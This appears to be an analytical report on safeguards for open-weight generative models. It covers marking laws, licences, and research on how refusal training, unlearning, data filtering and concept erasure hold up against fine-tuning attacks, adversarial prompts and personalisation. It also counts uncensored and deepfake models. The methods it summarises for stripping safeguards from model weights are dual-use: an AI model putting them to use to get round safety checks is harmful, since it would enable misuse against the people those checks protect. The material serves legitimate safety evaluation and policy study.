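California's AI Transparency Act took effect on the same day as the EU's marking duty. As amended in October 2025, it applies to anyone who produces a generative system with more than a million monthly users. Producers must put a hidden disclosure in pictures, video and audio, let users add a visible one, and provide a free detector. If they license their systems, the contract must require licensees to keep the hidden disclosure working. A producer that learns a licensee has disabled the disclosure has 96 hours to revoke the licence. With an open-weight model, this would end the licensee's right to use the model, but the downloaded copy would still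 run.

California also goes further than the EU in regulating the sites where people download models. From 1 January 2027, a site that offers the weights or source code of generative systems may not knowingly provide a system that lacks the required disclosures. The rule could directly affect Hugging Face and Civitai, but it is unclear how they should apply it to weights with no built-in watermark or to models with few users.

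China's labelling rules have been in force since September 2025. Online services must put visible labels on content that might mislead people and add hidden labels to the metadata. Watermarks are optional but encouraged. Social media platforms must check uploads for these labels, and app stores must check that AI apps can add them. The rules also forbid maliciously removing or forging labels, or supplying tools to do so.

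| | EU | California | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who adds the hidden mark | Providers of any size | Providers with over a million monthly users | Online services |
| Text covered? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Visible label | Deployers, for deepfakes and some published text | Optional for the user | Services, where content might mislead |
| Sites that host model files | No marking duty for bare models | From 2027, no systems without the required disclosures | No separate rule for model files |

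China's rules protect the mark more than the EU's do after a picture leaves the service that made it. The European Commission strongly encourages platforms to preserve marks, but Article 50 does not require this of a platform that only passes on other people's content.

### What licences add

A licence is a contract or a conditional permission, so a developer can use it to require things that the law doesn't. Black Forest Labs requires filters or manual review for most of its FLUX.2 models, though not for the smallest [klein] ones. The original Stable Diffusion licence forbids certain uses, such as exploiting children, and requires anyone who shares a modified version to pass on those restrictions, but it doesn't require anyone to keep the safety checker. Meta's policy for its Llama 4 language models forbids users from removing safety measures or presenting the models' output as human work.

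Rules against removing marks fit poorly with open-source licences, which by definition let people modify the software as they wish, as Bontcheva and colleagues accept. Companies that sign the Code must forbid customers from tampering with metadata marks, but for open-source models and systems they need only say in the documentation that leaving the marks in place is good practice.

No developer appears to have taken anyone to court for running an open image model without its filter. Suing would be difficult because a developer would have to find a public website, show that it uses the model, and prove that the filter is missing. The 15 audited apps and websites that used models under their own brand did not identify those models. These clauses probably influence established companies, whose lawyers read licences, much more than people who intend to misuse a model.

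### A hobbyist's website

Suppose Inês, a hobbyist in Lisbon, downloads the smallest FLUX.2 [klein] model and fine-tunes it on watercolours. In September 2026 she opens a free website under her own name that lets anyone generate pictures. Under EU law, Inês almost certainly must mark the pictures as AI-generated, even though several parties contributed to the site.

Black Forest Labs published a model, and the marking duty doesn't cover bare models. Hugging Face only supplied the files. If it had also run the model for visitors on its own page, its position would be less certain, and Rijsbosch and colleagues think it might then count as a provider. Inês is the provider because she turned the model into a system and offered it to the public. Neither the free site nor the model's open licence exempts her. The Act exempts purely personal use, but only for deployers. In the Commission's example,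 a family that puts a deepfake on its Christmas card doesn't have to label the card, but the provider of the tool still has to mark the picture.

Her site opened after 2 August, so she had no transition period. She can add signed metadata and a watermark with free software. She also has to make a detector available, which can be someone else's. If Black Forest Labs had trained a watermark into the weights, she could rely on it, but she would still be responsible if her fine-tuning had damaged it, so she would need to test pictures from her own version of the model.

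Inês also needs a filter. Her licence only recommends one, but without reasonable safeguards her site could fall under the new ban on systems that generate intimate images of real people.

A fine for missing marks may not worry her much. If she counts as a small business and the site brings in €5,000 a year, the most she could be fined is 3% of that, or €150. Her site would also be far below California's threshold of a million users. But if she uploaded her modified model to Hugging Face, California's rule for hosting sites might matter more to her than any fine, because from January the platform could decide it is safer not to host models that add no mark.

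## Safeguards trained into the weights

Because users can leave out a filter, developers who want a safeguard to reach everyone who downloads a model try to train it into the weights, as some do with watermarks. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, call such a safeguard durable if removing it by changing the weights is impossible or significantly harder. They cite the ratings for safes as an example of a carefully limited claim. A TL-15 rating means a safe withstands an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes. Someone with more time or better tools may still open it, but the buyer knows what the rating covers.

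A developer who doesn't want a language model to help anyone make a biological weapon has three main options. The developer can train the model to refuse such requests, or train it to lose what it has learned about the subject, which is called unlearning (or concept erasure, in image models). The third option is to remove the subject from the training data, so that the model never learns it. How well each method withstands later fine-tuning depends largely on how much of the knowledge remains in the weights.

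### Training a model to refuse

Developers teach a model to refuse by fine-tuning it on harmful requests paired with refusals, and they often add a stage that rewards safe answers. This changes how the model responds but leaves most of its knowledge in place. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes research by Jain and colleagues, who found that fine-tuning typically adds a thin "wrapper" over a model's abilities and rarely changes the abilities underneath. A little more training can then bring a hidden ability back.

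Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap*, measure how much the refusals are holding back. They multiply two shares:

effective dangerous capability = accuracy on hazardous questions × compliance with dangerous requests

Dombrowski and colleagues compared released and stripped versions of five Llama 3 models with between 1 billion and 405 billion weights. The larger the model, the more its effective capability rose when its refusals were removed. Effective capability is the share of hazardous questions a model answers correctly multiplied by the share of dangerous requests it complies with. In an invented example, a large model answers 70% of hazardous biology questions correctly and a smaller one answers 40%. If both comply with 5% of dangerous requests on release, their effective capabilities are 3.5% and 2%, so they look almost equally safe.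 If someone strips out the refusals and compliance rises to 95%, the figures become 66.5% and 38%.

Some tampering doesn't involve training. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* tests three models, two of them with safeguards meant to be harder to remove than ordinary refusals. It reports that harmful answers increased substantially when the testers manipulated the prompts or the models' internal calculations, both of which take fewer resources than fine-tuning.

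### Refusals in 21 models after tampering

Researchers used to test different defences with different attacks and measures, so nobody could say which defence worked best. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) ran the same nine attacks on 21 open-weight language models with up to about 8 billion weights. Six of the attacks fine-tune the model on harmful material, two fine-tune it on harmless material, and one alters its internal representations while it runs. For each model, the researchers tried 40 variations of each attack and kept the most damaging one.

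They scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, with 0 for a refusal and close to 1 for a specific, convincing answer. They counted an attack only if the model kept at least 90% of its original score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. This condition excludes attacks that damage a model so badly that its answers are harmful in tone but useless in practice. Without it, the most damaging attack on one model, Qwen3-8B, cut its MMLU-Pro score from 59% to 18%.

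For every model, at least one attack raised the harmfulness score above 0.74. The models with 7 to 8 billion weights and no added defence reached 0.86 to 0.90. Early tests on larger models, with 32 billion and 70 billion weights, gave similar results. The scores after tampering don't show how much protection each model lost, because some had weak safeguards to begin with. Mistral-7B-Instruct scored 0.64 before tampering.

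Five of the 21 models were versions of Llama 3 8B Instruct that other researchers had trained to resist tampering. The table compares two of them, CRL and TAR, with the ordinary version. CRL separates the model's internal representations of harmful and harmless material, and TAR simulates attacks during training.

| Version of Llama 3 8B Instruct | Worst harmfulness score after tampering | MMLU-Pro score before tampering |
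|---|---|---|
| No added defence | 0.88 | about 45% |
| CRL | 0.87 | about 45% |
| TAR | 0.76 | about 18% |

TAR made a modest difference, but few people would choose a model that had lost more than half of its score on general questions. (About 8 percentage points of the loss came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest from wrong answers.)

Hossain and colleagues then applied seven defences to three models. None reliably withstood the attacks. CTRL and T-Vaccine reduced the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores to between 7% and 9%, about what guessing would give, and average harmfulness after malicious attacks was still at least 0.70. Four other defences left average harmfulness within 0.04 of the undefended score on two of the models.

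This comparison may be a little unfair to the defences, because several were designed for weaker attacks. So Hossain and colleagues also tried a much weaker attack and adjusted two of the defences to resist it. One, Booster, cut the harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on a Llama model. Against the full-strength attack, every version of both defences had a harmfulness score of at least 0.82. A defence of this kind might help against careless tampering, but not against someone who keeps trying.

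Hossain and colleagues also measured the damage from harmless fine-tuning, which left Llama 3 8B Instruct with an average harmfulness score of 0.35, compared with 0.85 after malicious attacks. CRL reduced the 0.35 to 0.26. These averages use the most harmful result from each set of 40 trials, so a hospital that fine-tunes a model once on its own notes would probably see a smaller effect. It would still need to retest the model's refusals, because the developer's test results apply to the original weights.

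### Training a model to forget

Unlearning is meant to remove hazardous knowledge from a model as well as the model's tendency to share it. The developer collects a "forget set" of hazardous text and a "retain set" of ordinary text. Each layer of a language model represents the text it processes as lists of numbers. The developer trains the model until its representations of the forget set resemble random noise, while keeping its performance on the retain set as close to normal as possible. If this works, the model should score no better than chance on questions about the forgotten subject.

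Qi and colleagues re-examined RepNoise and TAR, two defences based on this idea that had seemed very durable. RepNoise's developers reported that their model still refused over 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. TAR's developers reported resistance to 28 attacks of up to 5,000 steps, where a step is one update of the weights after the model processes a batch of examples. Qi and colleagues used the kinds of attack that the developers had said their defences covered, and changed only details of the tests.

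Random variation between runs was enough to change the results. The original RepNoise test presented the training examples in the same order every time. Qi and colleagues shuffled them and ran each attack five times. In two of the three settings, the attacker's most successful run made the defended model almost as harmful as the undefended one. They also repeated three attacks on TAR and measured accuracy on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of weapons-related biology on which guessing scores 25%. In the inventors' tests, two of these attacks had failed completely and the third had raised accuracy to about 45%. In the attacker's most successful of five runs, all three attacks raised it above 60%, close to the model's accuracy before unlearning.

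An attacker can repeat an attack as easily as a researcher can. If one attempt in five succeeds, someone who makes five independent attempts has a 67% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.8⁵).

Attacks on both defences also generally became more reliable when Qi and colleagues used a popular training library instead of the inventors' own code. The format of the questions affected the results too. An early version of TAR scored about 25% on the standard test but over 45% when the testers presented the same questions in the model's usual chat format and read its full answers. Nobody had altered the weights, so the model already had much of the knowledge. A later version of TAR fixed this problem but became oversensitive to harmless biology questions.

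Qi and colleagues also criticise how TAR's inventors summarised their results. The inventors' main table gives the average over all 28 attacks, 20 of which were variations of the same kind of fine-tuning. An average can hide the most successful attack, which is the one an attacker would use. If 27 attacks left accuracy at 25% and one raised it to 65%, the average would be 26.4%, and the defence would look almost perfect.

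The most revealing test was to train the models on data unrelated to the forgotten subject, which shouldn't restore knowledge that has really been removed. But RepNoise largely stopped working after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, and the accuracy of a model protected with TAR on hazardous biology largely recovered after training on the retain set. Both defences had apparently hidden the knowledge without removing it, a weakness much like that of refusal training.

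This gap between inventors' claims and outside tests is common. Papers on new defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps or examples of harmful fine-tuning. Casper and colleagues estimate that the best methods last only several hundred steps when other researchers test them. They question how much resisting more steps would help, since even thousands may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Someone who can run 300 steps already has the equipment and skill to run 3,000. Qi and colleagues still see some value in weaker defences that stop people from removing safeguards by accident, provided the inventors claim no more than that.

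### Keeping hazardous text out of the training data

O'Brien and colleagues tried to prevent the model from learning the material in the first place. They trained several versions of a language model with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on ordinary text and others on text without documents related to biological threats. The full filtering process has two stages:

1. A program searches every document for terms on a blocklist. Another language model had compiled the list from 24,453 scientific documents about hazardous biology. Documents with fewer than two of these terms go straight into the training data.
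2. A small classifier reads the remaining documents and removes those that it judges hazardous. The researchers had trained it on about 198,000 examples, so that it could distinguish dangerous biology from ordinary biology.

A word search, which takes very little computing power, clears about 92% of the documents, so the classifier processes only the other 8%. The classifier used an estimated 0.83% of the computing power needed to train the model. Filtering took about a day and a half on 80 high-end graphics cards.

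The strictest filter skipped the classifier and removed every document that the blocklist caught, which was 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.4% in a shorter final stage. A milder version used the classifier in the final stage and removed 5.0% of the documents there. Both removed many harmless documents. When a chatbot's filter makes this kind of mistake, the user sees a blocked message, but here the model just learns a little less about nearby subjects. O'Brien and colleagues found no loss of unrelated abilities on standard tests, though they accept that the filters could have effects those tests don't measure.

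The researchers also had to correct WMDP-Bio, the test of hazardous knowledge. Someone who always picks the longest of the four answers gets 46% right without knowing any biology. The researchers therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone. They also made a harder version in which the model judges each answer without seeing the other three. The filtered models did no better than chance on this version.

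Next, they attacked the models by fine-tuning them on text about biological threats. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as the best defences added after training could withstand. Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia articles, the kind of test that RepNoise and TAR had failed, didn't improve the filtered models' hazardous knowledge. The same fine-tuning quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful material.

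The protection that 10,000 steps provides is harder to judge. The attack used less than 0.06% as much text as the original training and took about 17 hours on two graphics cards. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't much in absolute terms and that an attacker could easily run a few thousand more steps. They think good training material would be a bigger obstacle. The WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make, and they are only a fairly harmless substitute for dangerous material. But nobody has measured how much effort an attacker would need to collect training material that worked.

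### When the prompt supplies the information

A model can use information in its prompt even if it never learned that information in training. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers and asked each one with and without the relevant summary in the prompt. The models trained on filtered data performed well when they had the summary. Circuit breaking prevented this because it interferes with processing the subject as well as recalling it, but fine-tuning undid the protection.

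| Attack | Filtering | Circuit breaking | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on hazardous text | Resists much longer | Fails early | Resists much longer |
| Information in the prompt | Fails | Resists | Resists |
| Both attacks together | Fails | Fails | Fails |

This weakness matters because many language models can now search the web. If a search tool finds a dangerous paper and puts it in the prompt, the filter on the training data has no effect. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a model adds little in such cases, because the person could have done the same search. That is true of a single fact on a single page, but it is less convincing for a long project, where the hard part may be knowing what to search for and how to combine the results. A model trained without material on the subject might be worse at this, as an untrained person would be. Casper and colleagues note that, to their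 knowledge, nobody had directly compared filtered and unfiltered models on complex tasks.

Filtering also works better for facts, such as weapons science, than for behaviour, such as hate speech. Other researchers removed toxic text from training data, and their models were sometimes easier to manipulate than models trained on unfiltered data. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the difference arises because a technical fact may appear in only a few documents, so filtering those out removes the fact. Insulting someone or agreeing to a harmful request doesn't require such precise knowledge, and a model may even need examples of bad behaviour to learn to avoid it.

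The researchers also tried adding false information about biological threats to the training data. This didn't clearly improve on filtering alone, and it often raised the filtered models' scores on the hazardous questions. The researchers suspect that the false documents made the models familiar enough with biology to guess better.

The experiment had other limits. The models were small and weaker than other open models of their size, they hadn't been trained to hold conversations, and the tests covered one subject in multiple-choice form. There is some evidence that filtering works better in larger models. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) describes a finer method that removes individual tokens, using medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject. It estimates that a filtered model with 1.8 billion weights would need 7,000 times as much computing power to match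 an unfiltered one on medical text. The factor was smaller for smaller models.

These methods have to be applied before or during the original training. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on how models work internally, notes that they require large datasets, substantial computing power and access to the training process. A company that downloads a finished model can add a filter to its website in an afternoon, but it can't filter the data the model was trained on.

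### OpenAI's attack on its own model

Before releasing gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI tested it by fine-tuning it for misuse, and the result was less encouraging for data filtering. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good data and at least a million dollars for computing, but without the means to train a comparable model from scratch.

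Researchers first trained the model further, rewarding compliance. It then refused almost none of the unsafe requests, and its general abilities remained intact. On a test requiring long answers about biological threats, the released model scored 0% because it always refused, while the fine-tuned model scored above the human expert baseline of about 20%.

Wallace and colleagues then trained the model further on biology and on searching the web. It still scored below the expert baseline of 54% at finding errors in laboratory procedures. It beat OpenAI's o3, a stronger closed model at the time, by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and did worse on the other three. On tests from the non-profit SecureBio, it roughly matched o3. This comparison supports OpenAI's conclusion that the fine-tuned model stayed below its "High" level, because o3 was below that level too.

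Training for cyberattacks made little difference. The released model already answered every request in those tests, so there were no refusals to remove. Most of its failures came from general problems, such as managing time badly or giving up too early. Neither it nor o3 succeeded without hints in simulated networks that required a long series of steps.

OpenAI had also filtered gpt-oss's training data, reusing an earlier filter for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear hazards and roughly halving the amount of text from several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues tested the effect of that reduction by removing the refusals from gpt-oss and from o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability trained on the full amount of biology text, and comparing the two. The reduction should have made gpt-oss worse at biology, but the models performed about equally well.

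OpenAI's result doesn't necessarily contradict *Deep Ignorance*. A model that reads half of the texts on a subject can still learn most of the facts, especially if several texts repeat them, while O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove nearly every relevant document. OpenAI's tests also required more reasoning, and a larger model may work out some of what it hasn't read. Casper and colleagues conclude that the details of filtering probably matter a lot, but that developers publish too little about them for a proper comparison. OpenAI's result at least suggests that readers can't infer much about what a model can do from a model card that describes its data as "filtered".

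Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they may have underestimated the worst case, because they used fairly simple tools and small datasets and didn't try adding back the documents that had been filtered out. But their comparison with other open models was cautious in one respect, since they fine-tuned only their own model for misuse. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss model card*, at least one existing open model already came close to the fine-tuned gpt-oss on most of the biology tests, so the release would not significantly advance what open models could do. However, Wallace and colleagues point out that a series of releases that each add only a little to what is already available can still lead to a dangerous model.

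METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, was one of the outside experts OpenAI asked to review its method. It made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI adopted nine. METR considers five of its six most urgent recommendations fulfilled and the other only partly fulfilled. It had asked for clear criteria for classing a model as "High". OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds in advance for biology and chemistry, but it didn't share them, so outsiders can't check how close the fine-tuned model came to them. The review was also narrow, because OpenAI accepted only suggestions it could carry out within 14 business days and METR didn't assess whether releasing the weights was a good idea.

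### Filtered data in image models

The first Stable Diffusion image models were trained on LAION-5B, a huge collection of pictures and captions from the web. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that the collection contained a substantial amount of sexual content, as well as child sexual abuse material. The models could therefore produce explicit pictures once a user switched off the safety checker.

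Stability AI filtered explicit images out of the training data for Stable Diffusion 2. *Image-Perfect Imperfections* (2024) compares three versions of Stable Diffusion. Version 1.5 consistently produced many unsafe pictures. Version 2.1 produced fewer explicit pictures in response to openly sexual prompts, but filtering hadn't eliminated sexual content. Stable Diffusion XL did better still, but Stability AI hasn't disclosed how it trained that model, so the improvement can't be attributed to filtering alone.

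Some sexual content remained, for at least two possible reasons. The filter may have missed some explicit pictures, or the model may have combined things it learned from harmless ones, such as swimwear photographs and classical paintings. Casper and colleagues list it as an open question whether a model can gain unsafe abilities in this second way from data that has passed a filter.

### Erasing a concept from an image model

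Retraining an image model on filtered data is expensive, so researchers looked for ways to remove a concept from a trained model. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2023) introduced an early method, ESD, which fine-tunes the model to stop producing a chosen concept. In the paper's tests, ESD reduced nudity more than Stable Diffusion 2's filtered training data did. Other methods weaken the connections between prompt words and parts of the picture, or calculate new values for some of the weights without training.

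Erasure works well on standard prompts. *SafeDiffusion-R1* (2026) reports results on 4,703 prompts that tend to produce inappropriate pictures. An automatic detector found 646 nude body parts in pictures from the original Stable Diffusion 1.4, but only 18 to 23 with strong recent erasure and safety methods, a reduction of more than 96%. The paper's own method reduced the number to 15, at some risk of suppressing harmless pictures of related subjects.

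Prompts written to get around the erasure are a harder test. *M-ErasureBench* (2025) measures how often a model still produces the erased concept.

| Erasure method | Ordinary prompts | Adversarial prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.1% | 95.0% |
| ESD | 26.5% | 66.7% |
| UCE | 18.5% | 36.9% |
| Receler | 15.0% | 14.8% |

ESD looked fairly effective until it was tested with different prompts. Receler held up because its developers had trained it against adversarial prompts, but that doesn't guarantee it would withstand a new kind. *Stress Testing Concept Erasure with Large Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that fixed sets of prompts can make erasure look more robust than it is, because an erased concept may reappear when a prompt only hints at it or combines it with other things.

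These tests don't change the weights, but people who download image models often fine-tune them. Someone might train an adapter on photographs of a dog to put the dog in new scenes. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Erased but Recoverable*, found that such ordinary personalisation can weaken or even reverse an erasure, although the training images are unrelated to the erased concept. A developer could therefore release a model that passes every erasure test, and users could undo the erasure without knowing it existed.

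Li and colleagues trace part of the problem to the model's attention heads, small components that control how words and parts of a picture influence one another. Fine-tuning changes some heads a great deal and others very little. When the researchers fine-tuned models after an erasure, the outputs of the stable heads stayed closer to those of the original model than other heads' outputs did. Their method, SHACE, erases a concept without changing the weights of the stable heads. They report that concepts erased this way are less likely to return after several kinds of fine-tuning. However, SHACE is designed for users who fine-tune on unrelated subjects, and someone who wants the erased concept back can train on pictures of it.

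## Whether removable tools still reduce harm

The argument against add-on safety tools is that anyone who holds a model's weights can leave the tool out, and that the people who cause harm will do so. If both premises are true, the tool prevents no harm.

People who hold an open model's weights can remove its filter, but many people who use the model don't hold them. If the owner of a website built on FLUX.2 filters requests, visitors can't switch the filter off, though they can look for another site.

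The second premise is harder to check because it covers everyone who causes harm. It would be false if some harm came from people who never intended any, or who intended it but didn't bother to change the software. Most of the evidence consists of counts of modified models that people share online.

### Modified models in circulation

In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell (2025) searched Civitai for every model its uploader had tagged "Celebrity". They found 34,439 by the end of 2024, almost all meant to produce realistic pictures of a particular person. People had downloaded them 14.9 million times since November 2022. About 80% were LoRAs, and many uploaders said they had needed as few as 20 photographs to train one. One person depicted had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

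The researchers also labelled 15,349 variants of Stable Diffusion and Flux on Civitai and Hugging Face by hand, using their names and descriptions. They classed 2,083 as deepfake models, and 96% of those depicted women. The 96% figure comes from this smaller, hand-labelled set, but the most popular "Celebrity" models were similar, with 97 of the top 100 depicting women.

Counts of language models without safeguards depend heavily on the definition. In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) looked for any model on Hugging Face that lacked safeguards. They traced how 17,104 models descended from one another and from known datasets, and used this to infer which ones would answer harmful requests. They tested 84 of the models they had identified, and all 84 answered such requests. Their count includes models that never had safeguards, such as Mistral-7B-v0.1, which alone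 had more than 19 million downloads.

10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counts only models whose safety training someone had deliberately removed. It lists repackaged copies, which are compressed to run on ordinary computers, separately. Stokel-Walker's *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (2026) gives a simpler count, based on the tags uploaders use to say a model's safeguards are gone.

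| Source | What it counts | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Hawkins and colleagues | Civitai models tagged "Celebrity", up to December 2024 | 34,439 |
| Lin and colleagues | Language models without safeguards, including some that never had any | 11,598 |
| 10a Labs | Language models with safety training removed, January 2024 to March 2026 | 3,471 |
| 10a Labs | Repackaged copies of such models, same period | 8,164 |
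| Stokel-Walker | Models tagged as having safeguards removed, July 2026 | over 6,500 |

Hugging Face hosts about three million models, according to ABC Color's *Hugging Face bajo la lupa* (2026), so the 6,500 tagged models are about 0.2% of the total. But 10a Labs estimates that the number of new uncensored models published each month rose from about 89 to about 338 after a tool that automated their production came into use in November 2025.

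*Evaluation without Generation* (Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues, 2026) reports that offenders also fine-tune open image models to produce sexual images of particular children, including past victims of abuse. It cites the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which received 67,000 reports of AI-generated abuse material in 2024, up from 4,700 in 2023. The totals don't show how much of this material came from open models. The second premise is true of these offenders, because someone who trains a model for this purpose won't leave a filter running.

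### What the counts say about harm

The "Celebrity" models average about 430 downloads each, but the 100 most popular account for almost 10% of the total. Downloads are a poor measure of use, because one person may download 50 models and never open them, while another makes thousands of pictures with one. Hawkins and colleagues point out that the platforms can't supply statistics on intimate images, because people make the images on their own computers.

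It is also unclear how many of these models people use for sexual pictures. Uploaders tagged 14.5% of them "sexy" and well under 1% "nude" or "nsfw". But Civitai banned sexual depictions of real people at the time, so uploaders had a reason to avoid such words. People may use some of the other models for fan art or jokes, which can still be unwelcome to the person depicted.

The larger problem is that none of these studies measures how many people remove filters. A deepfake LoRA lets a model depict a particular person whether or not a filter is running. A filter that detects only nudity, like the one released with Stable Diffusion in 2022, wouldn't block a fake picture of a clothed politician. 10a Labs counted language models whose weights people had changed to remove refusals, and its definition excludes external filters and classifiers. These filters are separate from the weights, so nobody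 needs to publish a new copy of a model to remove them.

The counts show that many people want models without safeguards and that a fairly small group supplies them. Three accounts made 52% of the repackaged copies in 10a Labs' data. This supports part of the second premise, because people who want an unrestricted model don't need the skill to make one.

It is less clear what people do with uncensored language models. 10a Labs found 1,643 projects on GitHub, a site for sharing code, that use or recommend one. It classed 411 (25%) as explicitly malicious, such as tools for fraud or writing malware, and the rest as ambiguous. It used a language model to sort the projects in a single pass, and nobody checked the model's accuracy. The projects had about 11,600 stars (GitHub's bookmarks), an average of roughly seven each, so most probably have few users.

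Some people have legitimate reasons to want a model without safety training. A security company, for example, might need one to write test attacks against its own network. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who developed a tool for removing safety training, told Stokel-Walker that it merely turns a model into "an answering machine". Andrew Arditi, whose research helped make such tools possible, felt "a bit torn" about the results.

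### Accidents, casual misuse and product developers

Tse and colleagues recommend add-on tools, even though people can easily disable them, because they help prevent accidental misuse, deter unsophisticated people, and give other developers a starting point for their own safety systems.

The clearest gap in the argument from removability is accidental harm. A teacher who asks for a picture of a Greek statue and gets something pornographic doesn't want to remove the filter. The second premise doesn't account for this teacher, because it treats all harm as intentional. A filter also protects the teacher's pupils, who didn't choose the software.

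Whether filters deter misuse is less certain. A filter may stop a teenager who wants to embarrass a classmate and tries the first program he finds in a search, or it may just send him to the next one. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals can strip safeguards from language models themselves, but that a ready-made model with the safeguards already removed reaches far more people because anyone can download it.

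The GitHub projects are some indirect evidence that convenience matters even to people who want a model without safeguards. New projects rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. The rise began in mid-2025, several months before the number of uncensored models jumped. 10a Labs links it to the growth of Ollama, a program that makes models easy to install and run. About 43% of the projects mention Ollama in their instructions, compared with 14% that mention downloading from Hugging Face directly. One family of models powers 30% of the projects, mainly because Ollama offers it by default. Other things changed in 2025, including the quality of small models, so the timing doesn't prove that easier installation caused the growth. But if developers looking for an uncensored model mostly choose the most convenient one, many casual users will probably keep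 a filter that is on by default.

Free safety tools benefit product developers only if they use them. A company that offers an image generator in the EU now needs reasonable safeguards against intimate images of real people, and a free filter gives it something to test and improve. For other companies, the lack of safeguards is a selling point, so a free safety classifier makes no difference to them. Venice.ai, which offers access to 144 models, commissioned a language model with most of its refusals removed and charges customers to use it.

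### A thousand harmful attempts

The number of harmful pictures a filter stops depends heavily on the share of people who keep it on. Suppose people make 1,000 attempts to produce a harmful picture, and the filter catches 60% of harmful pictures, slightly better than the 52% that researchers measured for the 2022 safety checker. The filter stops 420 attempts if 700 come from people who keep it on, but only 60 if 100 do.

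Some people whose attempts fail will succeed with another program. The number of harmful pictures that the filter really prevents is then

prevented = *N* × *k* × *r* × (1 − *d*)

where *N* is the number of attempts, *k* is the share made with the filter on, *r* is its recall, and *d* is the share of blocked attempts that succeed elsewhere.

| Attempts with the filter on | Blocked | Prevented if half of those blocked succeed elsewhere |
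|---|---|---|
| 700 | 420 | 210 |
| 100 | 60 | 30 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

The argument from removability holds only if the last row describes what happens, or if everyone who is blocked succeeds somewhere else. Its supporters could reply that 30 out of 1,000 is close enough to zero. That is fair for a filter that is expensive or often interrupts harmless work, but copying a working filter into a new release costs a developer very little.

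The example overstates the filter's benefit in one respect, because people can try again. If a filter with 60% recall judged each attempt independently, it would block three attempts in a row only about 22% of the time (0.6³). In practice, a filter that blocks one request is likely to block a similar one, so it would block all three more often than this. A website owner can also suspend someone who keeps trying, which a filter on a home computer can't do.

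Attempts also differ in how much harm they do. Suppose each of the 700 attempts made with the filter does one unit of harm, and each of the 300 made without it does ten, because the people behind them are more committed. Total harm is 3,700 units, and the filter prevents 420 of them, or 11%, although it blocks 42% of the attempts. For rare and catastrophic misuse, such as an attack on a power grid, nearly all the harm might come from people who would remove the filter. For fake nudes at a school, much more of the harm could come from people who wouldn't know how to remove it.

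### How many people and products keep a filter

Nobody knows the value of *k* for people who run models at home, because their computers don't report which components are switched on. There is more evidence about public websites and apps, and it isn't encouraging.

In July 2026 the European non-profit AI Forensics published a study of image tools on Hugging Face. It tested nine of the most popular image-editing tools, and seven undressed a woman in response to a plain request. Stan (2026), in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*, adds that only 3% of the tools had any moderation. That figure must cover more than those nine, since one tool out of nine would be 11%.

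If harmful requests were spread evenly over such tools, and the 3% with moderation caught 60% of the harmful requests they received, they would stop 18 out of every 1,000. The real number could be higher or lower, because some tools get far more traffic than others. The 3% is also an imperfect measure of whether developers keep the filters they receive, because some of the underlying models may have come without a filter, and developers could have added moderation to those models themselves.

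According to an AI Forensics figure reported in a headline on the French site Developpez.com, 73% of requests were sexual (*73 % des requêtes sont à caractère sexuel*). These people were using ready-made tools on a public website, and many of them probably lacked the skill or patience to set up their own copy of a model, so the second premise seems wrong about them. They didn't have to remove a filter, because the tools' owners hadn't included one. Filters on those tools could have stopped some of the requests, but seven of the nine tools complied, so a filter on just one of them would mostly have moved people to the others.

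An earlier study by Lin and colleagues gives a rough figure for chatbots and similar products. Of the 188 AI applications they identified through seven online directories, 52 (28%) ran on at least one language model without safeguards. One of these services reportedly had over 14,000 active users, many of whom paid $19.99 a month. The study looked at the models and not at the software around them, so it doesn't show whether the other 136 applications had a safety classifier.

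The 2025 audit of watermarks found the same pattern on Hugging Face, where only two of the ten systems watermarked any of their pictures. Developers can forget to add a watermark just as they can forget to add a filter. When a filter is published as an optional extra, many small sites will therefore probably run without it, even if their owners mean no harm.

### False assurance

A weak tool could do more harm than no tool if people trust it too much. The owner of a small website might see that a model "includes a safety filter", assume that the filter covers violence (the 2022 safety checker didn't), and not look for another filter.

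Suppose the free filter in the example stops 60 of 1,000 harmful attempts on a website. If the owner would otherwise have paid for a better filter that stopped 500, the free one lets 440 more attempts succeed. But if the owner would otherwise have used no filter, it stops 60 attempts that would have succeeded. Developers can reduce the risk of false assurance by publishing what the filter covers and its error rates, so that the owner knows when to look for something stronger. False assurance is therefore a much better reason to describe a weak filter honestly than to withhold it.

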